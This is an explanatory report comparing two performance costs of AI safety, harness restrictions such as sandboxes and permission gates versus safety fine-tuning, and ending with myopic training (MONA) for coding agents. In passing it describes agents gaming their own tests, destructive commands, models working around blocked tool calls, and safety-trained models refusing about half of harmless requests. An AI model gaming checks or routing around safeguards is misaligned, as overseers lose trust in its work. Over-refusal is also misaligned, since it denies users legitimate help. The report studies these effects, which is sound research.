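# Two performance costs of AI safety: restricting the system and training the model

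## The model, the system around it, and what counts as a performance cost

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Companies turn these models into chatbots, coding assistants and other products by adding software that gives the model instructions, carries out actions based on the model's output and controls when the work ends. A developer can make the product safer by changing either the model or the software around it, but either change may make the product perform worse. The alignment tax is the performance lost by training the model to behave better, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The architectural cost is the performance lost by restricting the surrounding software while leaving the weights unchanged.

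"Alignment tax" also has a broad sense. LessWrong, a forum where AI safety has long been discussed, defines it as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, including developer time, extra compute and lost performance. Because the broad sense covers both of the costs compared here, this report uses the narrow sense from here on.

### From pretrained model to coding assistant

Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, is a convenient example because OpenAI has publicly described most of its parts. When a programmer asks it to fix failing tests, for example, Codex reads the files, edits the code and reruns the tests.

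Work on such a product begins with pretraining. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and in the process the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. The resulting raw model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Post-training is what the developer does to the weights after that. In preference tuning, the developer trains the model towards answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score well with a second model trained on human ratings, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Providers typically apply such methods before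 release so that their models refuse harmful requests, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026).

Reinforcement learning also builds skill. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and success earns a reward. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes this for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier Codex model, which practised on real coding tasks and learned to rerun tests until they passed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, credits such training with much of what current agents can do and says it suits software unusually well because a program can verify the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training, though it uses the term broadly to include giving a model more computing power when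 it generates answers. Developers therefore train skill and caution at the same stage, which makes it hard to tell how much performance is lost to caution alone.

After post-training, a model still only produces text. The harness is the software around it that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. Bolin (2026) describes the Codex harness in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the current permissions, the current folder and the programmer's request. The model then returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that lists files. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message with no tool call. In this cycle, called an agentic loop, the model acts, sees the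 result and chooses its next action without a person deciding each step.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example from Claude Code, a rival product with the same basic design. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the test suite and gets three failures. On its next turn it reads the source file and the test file. Then it edits the code, reruns the tests, which pass, and reports the fix in a last message. The number of turns is unlimited by default, but a developer can limit turns or spending. A limit of two turns would have ended this run before the edit.

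*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the degenerate case, in which the harness permits one call to the model and no outside action. Reid and colleagues instead say that a system without a loop is not an agent. They also call the extra software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold, and keep "harness" for the part that runs the loop. This is a difference in vocabulary, and the wider meaning of harness, which includes the scaffold, is simpler to use.

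### Two places to put a safeguard

A coding assistant told to "clean the folder" may delete more than the programmer wanted. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) addresses this kind of danger under two headings, one for model-specific measures and one for product-specific measures.

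The model-specific measure was training. OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during a run. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Such training doesn't block destructive commands, but it makes the model less likely to issue them in any product that uses the same weights.

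The product-specific measures change what happens when the model acts, without changing its tendencies. In the cloud, Codex runs in an isolated container with network access off by default. On a programmer's own machine, the operating system confines it to a sandbox where it can edit files only in the current project, though the user can approve running a command outside the sandbox. Claude Code allows finer control. A user can write a rule that blocks every command beginning with `rm`, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that such rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same program invoked in a different form, and Anthropic recommends a sandbox where the restriction has to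 hold.

A system with limits of this kind is a bounded configuration. The three types of limit are gated actions, bounded scope and the absence of an agentic loop. Gated actions run only after a person, a rule or a classifier allows them. Bounded scope is a fixed limit on tools, data, destinations, time or steps.

Developers have reasons to put safety measures in both the model and the system around it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reviews research that found later fine-tuning can undo trained refusals, even when the new examples are harmless. Trained tendencies also change between versions. OpenAI reported that, in agentic coding tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. But developers often introduce both kinds of measure together, which makes them hard for outsiders to tell apart. Along with training the model not to revert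 users' edits, OpenAI added new instructions to the prompt that the Codex harness sends. Those instructions are part of the harness but work only by influencing what the model tries to do, and a test of the released product would measure the combined effect of the training and the instructions.

### Measuring a cost: two configurations, the same tasks

A performance cost is a difference. Take a configuration to be a model *m* inside a harness *h*, and let *P*(*m*, *h*) be its performance on some fixed set of tasks. The cost of moving from a reference configuration to a safer one is then

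cost = *P*(*m*₀, *h*₀) − *P*(*m*₁, *h*₁).

If two systems differ only in their weights, and the difference comes from safety training, the performance loss is an alignment tax. If they differ only in the restrictions in the harness, the loss is an architectural cost. If they differ in both, the measured loss can't be divided between the two without a separate experiment.

Everything else has to stay the same, which is hard with harnesses because products change constantly for reasons unrelated to safety. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change the available tools, how context is handled and how the loop terminates, even when the model stays the same. Someone who compared last month's unrestricted Codex with this month's restricted one would also be measuring the effect of any unrelated changes made in between.

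The choice of reference model matters even more. Suppose a raw pretrained model completes 15 coding tasks out of 100, a version tuned only for helpfulness completes 70, and a version with refusal training on top completes 66. The safe version completes 51 more tasks than the raw model but four fewer than the helpful-only version. Comparing it with the raw model attributes to safety training all the competence that post-training added. Comparing it with the helpful-only version isolates the effect of refusal training, which is usually what people want to know, but leaves out any performance lost to the helpfulness tuning itself. Developers seldom release helpful-only versions, so outside researchers often have to use a different reference model.

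Research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, shows that it can be hard to choose a baseline for measuring performance costs. *Safety Tax* (2025) follows a model through three stages: before reasoning training, after it, and after subsequent safety training. Reasoning training raised the model's harmful score, on which higher is worse, from 16.70 to 60.40. Safety training then reduced both harmful behaviour and reasoning accuracy. Part of the safety training's effect was to reverse the increase in harmful behaviour from reasoning training, so comparing only the first and last models would miss both that increase and the accuracy lost in reversing it.

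*Safety Tax* uses "base model" for the model that has not yet learned to reason, while *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for s1.1-7B, which already has. *SAVeR²* (2026) also starts from a reasoning model. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to that model just before safety training, so there is no tax if performance holds steady or rises. This is a sensible way to judge one training step, but it doesn't show whether the finished model outperforms the model that existed before reasoning training.

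Harness restrictions raise the same problem. OpenAI first launched Codex in the cloud with no network access. This version was a large gain over a chatbot that cannot run code, but a loss compared with the same Codex with network access.

The measured cost can also depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI tested several models on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and GPT-5.2-Thinking declined or gave only a deliberately limited safe answer 30% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. These responses accounted for an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-Thinking's score. When OpenAI judges whether a model has dangerous capabilities, it counts such responses as successes to avoid mistaking caution for a lack of ability. A customer with a legitimate laboratory problem would count them as failures. Both ways of scoring suit their purposes, but they would give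 different costs for the same model.

### The forms a loss can take

Most published measurements cover only failed tasks, the easiest loss to count. But safety measures can make a coding assistant worse to use even if it still finishes every task.

A restricted system may need more compute. In its auto mode, Claude Code sends tool calls through a classifier, a separate model that blocks risky actions, and each check uses some extra tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the number as small, and the company has stopped charging subscribers on most plans for these tokens. The system also uses more compute when a harness blocks a command and the model spends further turns looking for another way.

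A safety restriction may make a task take longer or use up somebody's attention. An assistant that waits for approval stops while its user is away, and an overnight run can stall at the first prompt. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, by Anthropic's count, and may face dozens or hundreds in a day. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) than others do. That figure suggests the prompts slowed people down, but it comes from the company that sells the product, and people who switched to auto mode early may well have been heavier users anyway. A sandbox takes less attention during the work but more beforehand, because, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, someone has to configure it for each new capability.

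Some safeguards reduce performance for people they were not aimed at. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. They also interfere with harmless work, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which may give them a worse answer.

Measurements of performance loss most easily miss the tasks that people no longer attempt because of a restriction. When Codex had no network access, it could not install a missing software package partway through a job, and OpenAI later wrote that internet access unlocked uses that were "previously not possible". A benchmark containing only jobs that can be done inside the sandbox would show no loss from the missing network access. To avoid understating the loss, the task set has to include work that only the unrestricted system can do, in roughly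 the proportion that users want it.

### Autonomy and agency

People who worry about powerful assistants often say they want less autonomous ones, but the word can refer to two separate properties, autonomy and agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. It describes five levels, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the tools available. A program that runs unwatched in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An assistant with a browser, a terminal and a file system has high agency, but low autonomy if it stops to ask before each step.

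Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate agency separately from autonomy, on a five-level scale based on what a system can perceive and affect. The scale runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to writes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They accept the distinction between agency and autonomy but doubt that a designer can set the two independently. The less a person is involved, the fewer mistakes that person will catch, so a system that runs alone is reliable only if its agency is limited to what the model can handle unaided. The argument is plausible and fits how companies behave, but Safin and Balta offer it as reasoning about design, illustrated with a sketched diagram and not supported by measurements.

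Switching off the network in Codex lowers the assistant's agency but not its autonomy, since it can still work unsupervised for an hour on the files it has. Requiring a person to approve each command lowers autonomy without removing any tools. Training can also lower autonomy, because a developer can reward a model for stopping to ask. A gate can also work without a person. Claude Code's auto mode checks tool calls and blocks some of them without asking the user, and the harness goes back to asking for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

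## Performance lost through preference tuning and safety fine-tuning

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also change how it solves equations. Researchers measure this side effect by testing a model's knowledge and reasoning before and after safety training. Some have found no loss, but in one experiment a model's score fell by more than two thirds.

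### How safety training lowers ability

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of safety training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. For each pair, the training program adjusts each of the model's weights slightly, in the direction that most quickly makes the refusal more probable. The procedure does not check whether the model also needs those weights for mathematics or translation.

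Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe the resulting damage with a short formula. The loss is a measure of error on some task, and its gradient is the direction in weight space along which the error rises fastest. Let *s* be the gradient of the safety loss and *r* the gradient of the loss on an ordinary task, such as answering factual questions. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η*s*. To a first approximation, the error on the ordinary task then changes by

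−η⟨*r*, *s*⟩,

where ⟨*r*, *s*⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. When it is negative, every safety step makes the model slightly worse at the ordinary task. Researchers call the accumulated effect catastrophic forgetting. Sun and colleagues think it explains only part of the alignment tax, and mention poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals as other causes.

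Safety training can also reduce a reasoning model's performance when the training examples are written in a style unlike its own. Developers often take these examples from a different model or from human writers. Training on them pulls the model towards the unfamiliar style, which affects its mathematics as well as its refusals. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* suggests that this mismatch is the main cause of lost reasoning ability.

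Safety fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. If every training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, the data contains no requests that the model should consider and then answer. A model can fit this data perfectly by refusing everything, or by refusing any request that contains an alarming word. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process. Math tests seldom reveal this problem because few math problems resemble harmful requests.

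### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF to follow instructions. People preferred its answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including question answering and translation. OpenAI then mixed pretraining updates into the RLHF training, so that the model kept learning to predict ordinary text while it learned what people liked. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), this greatly reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

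Anthropic reported a different pattern in the same year. RLHF lowered the scores of its models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of its 13-billion and 52-billion models on tests that gave no worked examples. Anthropic called the gain an alignment bonus. But the comparison was with raw pretrained models, so some of the gain probably came from teaching the larger models to answer questions at all, and that gain could have hidden a smaller loss from teaching them caution.

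### Safety fine-tuning of reasoning models

The clearest evidence of a large loss comes from *Safety Tax*, in which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology fine-tuned three open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three were built from the same ordinary chatbot, Qwen-32B-instruct, but were trained to reason on different data.

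The researchers trained each model for five passes through 1,000 safety examples, once with their own dataset, DirectRefusal, and once with a sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always a single line, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long passages of reasoning, generated with a DeepSeek model, about what the user might want and why answering could cause harm.

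The researchers measured ability with AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). They measured harmfulness by sending each model 1,000 harmful prompts and using a classifier to count the harmful answers. The results for s1.1-32B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
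|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.91 points. Reasoning training had added 22.64 points, so the model ended up worse at these tests than the chatbot it came from. Its correct answers on AIME24 fell from 12 to 4. The safety training took about ten minutes on eight processors. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the prompts, nearly twice the original chatbot's rate.

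For the other two models, the researchers reported only GPQA scores. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 55.56% to 40.40% and LIMO's from 49.49% to 34.85%, while reducing harmful answers to 6.3% and 1.2%. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by only about one point. The researchers suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model, which fits the idea that unfamiliar text causes the loss. But SafeChain reduced DeepSeek's harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, LIMO lost about eight points of accuracy, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

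These results contradict SafeChain, which reported that training on its data made models safer and improved some reasoning scores. The results also vary between laboratories. When the refinement researchers trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, its MATH500 score fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, not to 48.8% as the other group had found. Both groups found a substantial loss, but its size evidently depends on details of training and testing that are easy to overlook.

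*Safety Tax* covers only supervised fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make its R1 model safer. *SAVeR²* tested reinforcement learning on distilled DeepSeek models, using two standard algorithms and a reward that depended only on whether the answer was safe. Average scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.50 to about 62 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 73.35 to a little over 72 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These losses are far smaller than those in *Safety Tax*, but the training method may not be the reason. Supervised training on another safety dataset, STAR-1, lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by only about 4 points. The refinement researchers also trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1 and measured a loss of 17 points, though on a different set of tests. The loss seems to depend heavily on the model.

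### Methods that reduce the loss

If unfamiliar data causes the loss, developers could have the model put the data into its own words. Distribution-grounded refinement prompts the model to rephrase the reasoning and answer in each safety example, then fine-tunes it on the rephrased version. It keeps the original when the rephrasing is too long or turns into commentary on the instructions.

s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the DirectRefusal dataset cut that to 18.5%, while fine-tuning on a rephrased version cut it only to 48.7%. With R1-ACT, another safety dataset, the scores were 21.1% and 42.3%. Rephrasing helped less with STAR-1, raising the score from 40.7% to 44.1%. The paper's headline improvement of 30.2 points is the difference between the two DirectRefusal results, but the model trained on rephrased data still scored 9.1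 points below the original model. Safety scores stayed high, although the DirectRefusal model's score on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

The researchers also varied the amount of unfamiliar text by changing how many training examples they rephrased. With 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rephrased to 66.4% when all were. This supports their explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because rephrasing DirectRefusal also replaces one fixed line of reasoning with hundreds of different ones. The added variety may have helped as much as the familiar style.

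Their best result came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With rephrased data, s1.1-7B's safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2%. With the original data, the safety score did not change, so the model had apparently not learned from the training. LoRA doesn't reliably protect ability, either. Sun and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in a longer programme of safety training, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67.28% to 16.82%. Ordinary training of all the weights lowered it only to 43.25%.

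Sun and colleagues' own method, orthogonal gradient projection, acts on the training step. They take a small set of ordinary tasks, compute the gradient *r* for those tasks, and remove from the safety gradient *s* the part that lies along *r*:

*s*′ = *s* − (⟨*s*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

The inner product of *s*′ and *r* is zero, so to a first approximation a step along *s*′ does not affect performance on the ordinary task. With several reference tasks, the method removes the part of *s* that lies along any of their gradients. About 100 to 200 examples per task were enough.

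In the longer programme (supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO), projection raised Llama's IFEval score after safety training from 43.25% to 57.67%, recovering more than half of the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it raised the score from 51.94% to 63.96%, almost back to the original 64.33%. Projection made Llama slightly less safe, lowering its score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 99.87% to 94.48%. It also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which was 73.50% before safety training, 72.14% after ordinary safety training and 70.64% after safety training with projection. The paper's summary measure rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen, but it averages safety gains with changes in ability, so the rise can't be read as a reduction in the performance cost.

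Projection protects only the abilities covered by the developer's reference data. When Sun and colleagues used helpfulness data alone as their reference, Qwen's score on a test of short factual questions stayed well below its original level. Truthfulness data alone restored that score but left instruction-following lower. Developers can instead mix ordinary data into the training, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In Sun and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning test, mixing took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes for projection and 1 hour 49 minutes for plain safety training. Mixing also weakened the safety training. Qwen scored 70.38% on StrongREJECT, compared with 90.48% after plain safety training.

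*SAVeR²* combines both approaches within reinforcement learning. The model trains on safety and reasoning tasks together, and the training program changes the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. The average score across mathematics, coding and knowledge tests rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.35 to 73.84 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper describes this as effectively eliminating the safety tax.

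That claim is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test, LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a loss that doesn't show up in the average. The model also had extra reasoning practice that the starting model lacked. A model given the same practice without any safety training might have scored higher, and the gap between its score and the finished model's would be the performance lost to safety training. The researchers use that comparison when they derive the performance lost in a single training step, but their reported scores compare the finished model with the starting model.

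### Losses that accuracy tests miss

Safety training can make a model much less useful without lowering its mathematics score. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless question in XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests resembling harmful ones. It answered 49.8% of them after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and 49.2% after training on STAR-1. The refinement researchers found that the model's outputs repeated stock phrases from its training data.

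Very little training produces this behaviour. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and cut the share of harmless questions it answered to 51.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already knew which requests were harmful and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. The XSTest results suggest that the model learned something cruder than refusing the requests it knew were harmful.

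Including harmless requests in the training data helps a model keep answering them. The R1-ACT dataset teaches a model to state whether a request is harmful before it responds. s1.1-7B answered 81.2% of the harmless questions after training on the full dataset, but only 43.8% after training on ten of its examples, all of them harmful.

*SAVeR²* shows the same trade-off in a different model. Across three tests of harmless prompts, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrongly refused 4.67% before safety training and 47.67% after it. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced the rate to 22.33% but also lowered the average safety score from 98.99% to 96.05%. The safety results in the paper's main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so the reasoning scores that appear to show no loss from safety training probably come from a model that refused nearly half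 of the harmless prompts.

Post-training can also damage calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports a severe loss of calibration that the usual focus on accuracy overlooks. People who use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check would notice this loss even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

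### A geometric account

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why safety training reduces some abilities more than others. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each ability correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the representation along the safety direction makes the model safer, and moving it along the mathematics direction makes it better at mathematics. Training can move the representation only a limited distance *B*, because preference tuning usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point.

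Let *v* be the safety direction, as an arrow of length 1, and let *C* be the capability subspace, the part of the space that the ability directions span. Young defines the tax rate as

τ = ‖*P*<sub>C</sub>*v*‖²,

where *P*<sub>C</sub>*v* is the projection of *v* onto *C*, or in other words the shadow that the safety direction casts on the capability subspace. The rate is 0 when the safety direction is perpendicular to every ability, and 1 when it lies entirely among them.

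In a small example with three dimensions, the first affects mathematics, the second affects translation and the third affects neither. The safety direction is *v* = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Its projection onto the first two dimensions is (−0.6, 0), so the tax rate is 0.6² = 0.36, and all of it falls on mathematics. If *B* is 1 and the developer uses all of it to move along *v*, safety rises by 1 and mathematics falls by 0.6.

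The developer can do better than that. If α is the angle between the safety and mathematics directions, the greatest safety gain Δ*S* for a given change in mathematics Δ*C* is

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

Here cos α is −0.6 and sin α is 0.8, which gives these values:

| Change in mathematics | Greatest safety gain |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| +0.2 | 0.66 |

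The first four fifths of the possible safety gain doesn't lower the mathematics score, and the last fifth lowers it by 0.6. Gradient projection uses this reasoning, discarding the harmful part of each step and keeping the rest. Sun and colleagues work with directions in the weights, while Young works with directions in the representation. The translation score doesn't change in any of these cases because the safety direction has no component along the translation direction.

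The formula for τ has a weakness because squaring the overlap removes its sign. If the safety direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8), the tax rate would still be 0.36, but moving along it would improve mathematics by 0.6. Young says that at a rate of 1, any gain in safety requires a loss of ability, but under Young's own definitions this is true only if the two directions oppose each other. To predict a loss, a developer would need to know both the sign and the size of the overlap.

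Young also uses the theory to predict how the tax changes with scale. Some overlap is accidental, because a model packs many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If the features are packed at random, the expected accidental tax is the number of unrelated abilities divided by the number of dimensions, so 50 abilities in a model with 4,096 dimensions would add about 1.2 percentage points to the tax rate. This part shrinks as models grow, as long as the number of abilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The rest comes from the tasks themselves and would remain at any size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. The prediction fits Anthropic's finding that only its smaller models lost ability. Young has not tested it, but proposes doing so by measuring the loss on each task across models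 of different sizes.

The theory assumes that a model represents safety and ability as linear directions. If the representation is more complicated, the angle between the two directions won't predict the performance loss. Young supports the assumption with earlier work that found a single direction controlling refusal, but acknowledges that the theory describes only small changes near the starting model and average behaviour across inputs. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so it doesn't help a developer who has chosen the wrong one. Young notes that it accounts for several published results, including those in *Safety Tax*, but doesn't count them as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them too.

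The directions seem to move during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning erodes a model's safety, and argues that defences fail when they ignore how the sensitive directions shift as the weights change. Sun and colleagues found something similar. When they calculated their reference directions only once, Qwen scored 1.50% on short factual questions, no better than the 1.57% it scored without projection. Updating the directions every five steps raised the score to 3.35%.

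### The case for a negative tax

If training a model for safety also makes it more capable, and vice versa, the alignment tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on LessWrong, argues that alignment researchers were wrong to expect safe AI to be significantly less capable than an unaligned equivalent. The post cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey is evidence of what researchers believe and doesn't measure the tax.

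The best measurement supporting the view that preference tuning need not reduce performance is Anthropic's alignment bonus. The result is plausible because a model that understands what its user wants will probably be more useful and less likely to do something the user would object to. If RLHF also turns a text predictor into a product, developers have little reason to see it as a burden.

But the performance gain is for RLHF as a whole, so teaching caution may still have reduced performance, and the small gains in *SAVeR²* came from training that included reasoning practice. The large losses on DirectRefusal are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training generally improves performance, though DirectRefusal is an unusually blunt dataset.

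A commenter on *the case for a negative alignment tax* argues that scripting an agent to think through an action's consequences before taking it should improve performance if the agent considers whether the action will work and what its downsides are. Asking the agent to consider the ethics as well takes slightly longer, so that part slightly reduces performance. Because the script is part of the harness, the extra time is an architectural cost, not an alignment tax in the narrow sense.

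### Small open models and frontier systems

Most of these measurements come from open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can afford to retrain them. The largest model tested is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, which *SAVeR²* trained on 1,024 processors. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 86.63% to 85.29%, while a measure of how often its reasoning correctly identified the risks in a request rose from 37.98% to 72.99%. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, and the heavy losses in *Safety Tax* were in reasoning. The main results for R1 include no mathematics or coding scores. DeepSeek had also given R1 safety training before releasing it, so the comparison measures only the effect of further safety training.

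Some evidence suggests that larger models lose less performance. In the refinement experiments, training on DirectRefusal lowered the MATH500 score by 71 points for s1.1-7B and by 18 points for s1.1-32B, which agrees with the pattern Anthropic found earlier. However, two sizes of one model are a weak basis for extrapolation, and Canale notes that most published comparisons of this kind cover only two to five sizes.

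Canale's own experiments measure how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target. Across Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For risky statements about the model's own dispositions, it grew roughly as the 0.48 power of size, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. That is encouraging for developers' budgets, but the computation figures don't measure how much ability the training removed, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

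Developers of closed frontier models are in the best position to measure this performance loss, because they have the helpful-only versions that outsiders usually lack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 results relied on this access, but the models they describe are now four years old.

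## Myopic training objectives and what they give up

Refusal training and preference tuning usually score a model one answer at a time. An agent is harder to judge, because an early action that looks harmless may set up a bad result many steps later. Some safety researchers therefore propose a myopic objective, which rewards each step on its own and passes no reward back from later outcomes. Reinforcement learning gets much of its power from later outcomes, so ignoring them should make an agent less capable, though this depends on how well the reward matches what the developer wants.

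### From ordinary reinforcement learning to MONA

Suppose an agent works through a task in *T* steps. At step *i* it is in a state *s*<sub>i</sub>, takes an action *a*<sub>i</sub> and receives a reward *r*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

*r*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) + E[ Σ<sub>j=i+1…T</sub> γ<sup>j−i</sup> *r*(*s*<sub>j</sub>, *a*<sub>j</sub>) ].

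The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the sum of all later rewards, averaged over the ways the task might unfold. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much those later rewards count. Because of the second term, an agent can learn to make a move that earns no immediate reward, as a chess player learns to sacrifice a piece.

Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term:

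*r*(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>).

This is the ordinary objective with γ set to 0. On its own it gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed putting some foresight back through the reward. Their method, which they developed at Google DeepMind, is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains the agent to maximise

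*r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>).

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a program or another model, but must judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. It does not address hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps in combination, because training gives each step no credit for rewards earned later. An agent could still stumble on such a hack if each step happened to look good by itself.

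In a two-step coding task, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. Suppose thorough tests earn 0.10 and the program then earns 0.60 on average, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and the program then earns 1.00. With γ at 1, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards and favours trivial tests, which total 1.08 against 0.70. MONA counts only the first reward when training the test-writing step, so it favours thorough tests, which earn 0.10 against 0.08.

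### The coding and loan experiments

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time, on a task of this kind. The model wrote ten tests for a short Python problem, and a second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote the code and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers ran each training method ten times with identical rewards, so the methods differed only in whether the reward for the code was also used to train the test-writing step. They judged the finished code with high-quality tests that were not used in training.

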